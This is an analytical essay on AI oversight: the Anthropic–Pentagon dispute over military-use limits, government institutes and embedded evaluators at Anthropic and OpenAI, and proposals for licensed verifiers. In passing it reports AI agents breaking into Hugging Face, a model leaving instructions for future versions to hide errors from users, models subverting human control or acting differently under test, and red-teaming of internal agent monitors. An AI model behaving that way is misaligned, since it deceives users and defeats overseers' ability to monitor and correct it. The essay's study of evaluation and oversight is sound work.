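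### What a restriction is worth when rivals do not share it

The Pentagon had far more leverage over Anthropic as part of the government than as a customer. Its contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the $14 billion in revenue that Anthropic then projected for 2026. Anthropic estimated that the ban on contractors put "multiple billions of dollars" at risk that year. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

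Lin's injunction removed most of that threat. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A supplier with fewer other customers, or without a quick injunction, might have had to give in.

OpenAI extended its contract with the Pentagon almost at once. TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* reports that the original wording of the deal would have allowed the uses Anthropic had refused, and that OpenAI soon had to change it. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had "deserved more deliberation than they got". Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater", though he had just lost the business to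 OpenAI. The episode suggests that a supplier's staff and the public can restore part of a limit the customer has rejected.

The military did not replace Claude immediately after its removal was announced. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In April, news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. On 20 November, after the 180 days had run out, Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He did not say that it had stopped using Claude altogether.

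Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. That ban is much wider than the two limits in the court record, but he may have been describing the company's ordinary terms.

Anthropic's limits on military use therefore lasted while the Pentagon wanted its product and was willing to accept them. They stopped binding the military once Hegseth insisted on unrestricted use and a large rival was ready to allow it. Other developers have since seen how the Pentagon can respond to such a refusal. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can also treat restrictions trained into a model as grounds for excluding the developer, which gives each developer a reason to include fewer restrictions.

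## Government institutes and independent evaluators that test AI companies' models

Anthropic could set terms for the Pentagon because it owned the model. Ownership also lets a developer decide who may test its models. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to give its evaluators access to a model, but the British and American government institutes that test models need the developer's permission, as do private organisations that do similar work.

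The two institutes are a little over three years old, and each has continued through a change of government. The agreements that put private evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI date from October and November 2026. They show what the companies were willing to concede, but it is far too early to tell whether the evaluators will become too comfortable with the companies. Meta's Oversight Board, another overseer that a company invited in, has a longer record because it has operated since 2020.

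### The two government institutes

In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit on AI risks, Britain turned a taskforce it had set up earlier that year into its AI Safety Institute. The United States announced an institute with the same name that week, after an executive order by President Biden, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both institutes were meant to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, but neither could compel a developer to take part. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with both.

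The governments that founded the two institutes soon left office. In Britain, Labour came to power in July 2024 and kept the institute, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, his commerce secretary turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation.

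Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) reports that the American centre kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and, in May 2026, announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway doubts that the centre is independent, since it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She also cites industry sources who told the New York Times that the administration had "sidelined" it. The centre was still changing leaders in spring 2026, when Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would be its next director.

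The comparison with Bosnia suggested that open-ended powers grow unless somebody else limits them. But these institutes had almost no powers, and new governments narrowed their work, keeping security and dropping much of the rest. The prediction that outside authority loses support first among its own backers fits the American case better, since the companies were still cooperating when the centre's own government sidelined it. A year later, the same administration cited the centre to show that somebody had assessed Claude Fable 5.

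Voluntary access is also uneven. In April 2026 the British institute published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether four models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. The study reports that testers could read the full *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, for three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5. That text can show whether a model suspects it is being tested. Without it, testers are less likely to find out whether a model behaved well because of the test.

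A company that shares more with testers gives them more chances to find something embarrassing. If customers or politicians compare published results without noticing the difference in access, the more open company may look worse. Levi argues that taxpayers stop paying when they think others are getting away with paying less, and a developer could likewise stop cooperating with testers if it thinks its competitors are getting away with sharing less.

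### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Outside testers have long known that they can learn little from a quick look at a nearly finished model. METR, the best-known private evaluator of advanced models, grew out of ARC, a research group that tested GPT-4. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, ARC warned that it could not reliably judge GPT-4's risks without testing the final version and doing some further training of its own. METR's early work with developers was informal, and the companies gave it computing credits and some access that the public did not have.

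OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about the company's models' abilities and safeguards. An evaluator who only checks such claims starts from the company's own list of concerns. *Embedded* evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, with some access to its training records, internal tools and staff, so they can look for problems missing from that list.

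Two pieces of work in 2026 showed what access to AI companies' internal systems and records might add to outside evaluation. According to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Tests of a released model would not have found them, because customers never see those systems. Then, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, examine its internal records.

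The second investigation was hurried. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The public still learned far more about the attack from them than it would have otherwise.

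On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow. On 29 September both firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories promised internal controls and independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

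The accord also asks for less than the two chief executives had promised. A company that hires an outside auditor but gives it limited access can still comply with the accord, even though this would break the executives' pledge.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters, the six people on the team have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

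With some exceptions, employees may tell the team whatever they would tell a colleague working on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four requirements for an evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when a test has gone wrong, for example because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims.

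METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories the two organizations defined in advance. METR may then tell the public that it removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the information itself.

This was a change of position for Anthropic. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Public pressure and METR's willingness to state its conditions probably helped, though Reuters' source says only that Anthropic had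 recently become more open in the talks.

Most evaluators get less than METR does. Anthropic has three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly dispute |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much as in the second tier |

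SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator and a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy during the review. Another evaluator, Faculty, is Accenture's AI business. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so it has more to lose from an unfavorable report than a nonprofit does.

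The redaction rule is the best part of METR's agreement. It separates the details that Anthropic may keep secret from the conclusions that METR may publish, and it makes abuse of redactions visible. Anthropic still decides what belongs in a protected category, and METR can only complain if it disagrees. An opinion piece in the Financial Express suggests giving that decision to an independent reviewer with security expertise. METR would then also not have to choose between disputing a redaction in public and staying on good terms with Anthropic.

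Excluding the architecture could leave a serious gap if new designs make a model's reasoning harder to read. METR might then find that its monitoring tools no longer work but be unable to explain why.

Another concern is the amount of work. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of experience. He thinks six people will spend most of their time just keeping up. Krell sells security services, but a simple calculation supports his point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team can carefully read a random 5% of the company's records of what its agents did. The chance of seeing at least one example of a type of misbehaviour is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or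 about 64%, if it appears in twenty records, but only 5% if it appears in one.

METR will not pick what it reads at random, and it can use AI systems to search the rest. But the Hugging Face investigators had already found that such systems missed important details, and the event that matters may be a rare one.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company told him only verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody explained what he had said wrong or when he had said it.

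According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni similarly says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. The three believe OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out or working with outsiders. Korbak had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

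OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company alleged misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside group but gave no details.

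Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employer can have good reasons for not publishing what former staff did, and the three researchers naturally want people to believe they did nothing wrong. But contact with an evaluator was apparently part of the reason they lost their jobs, and this alone may damage oversight. An employee who sees a colleague lose his job over conversations with METR, and cannot find out which conversations, will probably say less to the next evaluator.

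In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion with them. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Clear written rules on what staff may share would make that assurance more convincing.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, whose work includes examining the quality of AI evaluations; and Goodfire, which develops tools for seeing what happens inside a model. The table compares these agreements with METR's agreement with Anthropic.

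| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control | Misbehaviour in the largest training run | Quality of safety tests after training | Monitoring and debugging of training |
| Duration | Under way since October | Four months | First phase covers one run | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 | Short pilot |
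| Access | Close to that of the company's risk teams | Agreed models, periods and questions | Model versions and records from that run | Selected models, tests and documents | Internal models and systems |
| Speaking with staff | Much as colleagues do | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | As the two sides agree | People OpenAI approves | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | No veto, but defined redactions | Two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions | Report to follow | Nothing on internal-only models | Mainly for OpenAI, with some findings public |
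| What the company supplies | Computers and offices | Tools and computing power | Agreed resources | Tools and computing power | Access, while Goodfire brings its own software |

Financial ties are harder to compare. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. In a later post on thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company fix its training is different from telling the public whether the resulting models are safe.

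Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six to study whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. There is reason to ask these questions because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has published findings that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users.

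OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) explains. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

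Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Readers who know what the evaluators could not see are less likely to mistake a missing finding for a clean result. The right has already proved useful. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

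Limited access is a particular problem for claims that something has never happened. One clear example could show that OpenAI's models have tried to subvert control during internal use, but ruling it out would require Apollo to search nearly everywhere they could have tried. Apollo can only examine the models and periods that OpenAI has agreed to.

Mowshowitz concludes that these terms do not keep Altman's promise, though he is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, their projects are short, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Balesni writes that he saw evaluators bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, since Altman had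 already promised them much more.

OpenAI says in its defence that each evaluator gets what its question requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that the company calls this a first phase and plans more embedded assessments later. The defence is fairly convincing for Transluce, which is examining a defined set of tests, but less so for METR, because an evaluator looking for unexpected failures cannot say in advance which records it will need. Limiting how many people have access does reduce the risk of theft, but Anthropic has the same worry and gave six outsiders much wider access.

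OpenAI may soon have less say over who reads its records, because California sued the company in the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to produce documents that it would not have shown an invited evaluator.

### What six years of Meta's Oversight Board suggest

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts, began taking cases in October 2020. Meta, then called Facebook, put $130 million into a trust for the Board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, so the Board has more security than an evaluator that wants another contract from the company it tests.

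Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law, but the Board's policy recommendations are only advice. The Board has decided well over a hundred cases, and by the end of 2025 had made more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had acted on about 75% of them.

This is a good record for an overseer that depends on the company's cooperation, but a small change to a notice counts as much towards the percentage as a change to a whole policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, which the Board could not prevent. In April the Board criticised the company for acting hastily and not saying whether it had first studied the effects on human rights. Meta had continued to accept rulings on individual posts while rewriting the rules the Board used to judge them.

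The Board also had trouble getting information from Facebook. When it reviewed the company's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven, including some about how the platform's design had spread his posts. Later that year the press revealed how a programme called cross-check shielded prominent users from the normal rules. The Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme.

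AI evaluators should therefore expect companies to accept advice on tests and monitoring more readily than advice against releasing a profitable model. They should also expect to learn some important facts from newspapers. The pattern is credible for Meta because it covers six years, but it comes from only one company.

AI evaluators differ from Meta's Oversight Board in several ways that weaken the comparison. Anyone can look at a disputed post and judge the Board's decision, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can check an evaluator's judgement of an unreleased model. An evaluator such as METR also cannot stop a training run, whereas the Board can at least restore a post. The Board mostly decides questions of values, on which reasonable people will always disagree. Evaluators mostly try to establish facts, so later events can prove them wrong, which may give them a reputation worth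 protecting. An AI company can also choose among several evaluators, while Meta has only one Board.

### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed turning that choice into a regulated market. In their 2023 version, the government sets the results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The nonprofit Fathom has a related plan for "independent verification organizations". According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, developers would opt in, obtain a certificate from a licensed verifier and receive partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the required results could lose its licence.

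This arrangement is attractive because a government would not have to hire hundreds of specialists who can earn far more elsewhere. Verifiers would compete, and better tests could win them business. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, also thinks the arrangement could keep technical facts separate from political decisions. Scholl doubts this because solid evidence has not kept vaccines out of politics.

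Scholl's main objection draws on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to another agency if one refused to give the top rating. The agencies had official approval, much as the verifiers would. Stricter agencies would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

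Letting a developer try several verifiers can make it much more likely to get a dangerous model certified, even if nobody is corrupt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each verifier has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that must accept the first result has a 20% chance of getting such a model certified. If it can try three verifiers and publish only the best result, its chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and with five it is about 67%. New York employers can already do something similar with the auditors of their hiring software.

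Defenders of licensed verifiers can answer that this argument is about who chooses the verifiers and who pays them. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has also endorsed the idea. A regulator could also assign verifiers at random. Scholl replies that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

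In an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the pollution readings, and later the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. The auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Verifiers of AI models could likewise compete for pay that rewards accuracy.

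The difficulty in AI is rechecking an evaluator's findings. Nobody can yet find out whether a model would deceive its developer next year as reliably as a second inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Until somebody can, rewarding accuracy will work better for questions such as whether a known bypass still works than for the largest risks. Hadfield and Clark's version has an advantage here because its private regulator could impose penalties of its own, whereas Scholl complains that Fathom's verifier could only refuse a certificate and lose a customer.

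### California, Congress and the public

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. OpenAI had announced its support for both. The laws deal more with who may call themselves an auditor than with whether developers must give auditors access. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

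Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both laws, worries that evaluators depend on the companies. Some evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A standard or registry will not remove that fear while companies choose their evaluators, but a law requiring companies to admit evaluators could, if it also kept them from replacing a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to admit several groups, each with full editorial control and the same access as the company's own safety staff.

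Legal requirements also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, says organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires them to act. An evaluator may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. New York's hiring law supports this concern, but OpenAI's terms for voluntary access have also been minimal, so the problem is not unique to legal requirements.

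The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put outside evaluators inside the leading U.S. AI companies. Its sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). OpenAI had already proposed a federal framework in June that would build on state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A CDT paper warns that such rules can invite capture and create "regulatory moats", requirements that established companies can afford and new rivals cannot. That would explain some of the big developers' support, though they also have reason to prefer one national rule to separate state rules.

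Voters seem to want compulsory testing. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring of 2026, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing for advanced models. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 who should run safety tests, 72% chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies themselves. Neither survey asked people to weigh testing against higher prices or slower progress on the same terms, so support may be weaker than these figures suggest.

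So the public prefers the testers with the least legal power. People may also imagine evaluators who are more independent than a team whose interviewees the company has selected. A poll that described OpenAI's and Anthropic's actual terms would better measure whether people consider embedded evaluation legitimate.

Miranda Bogen, who runs CDT's AI governance work, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". If METR reported that a model was too dangerous to use inside Anthropic, the company could publish the report and keep using the model. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators secure access, but somebody else would still need the power to act on what they found.
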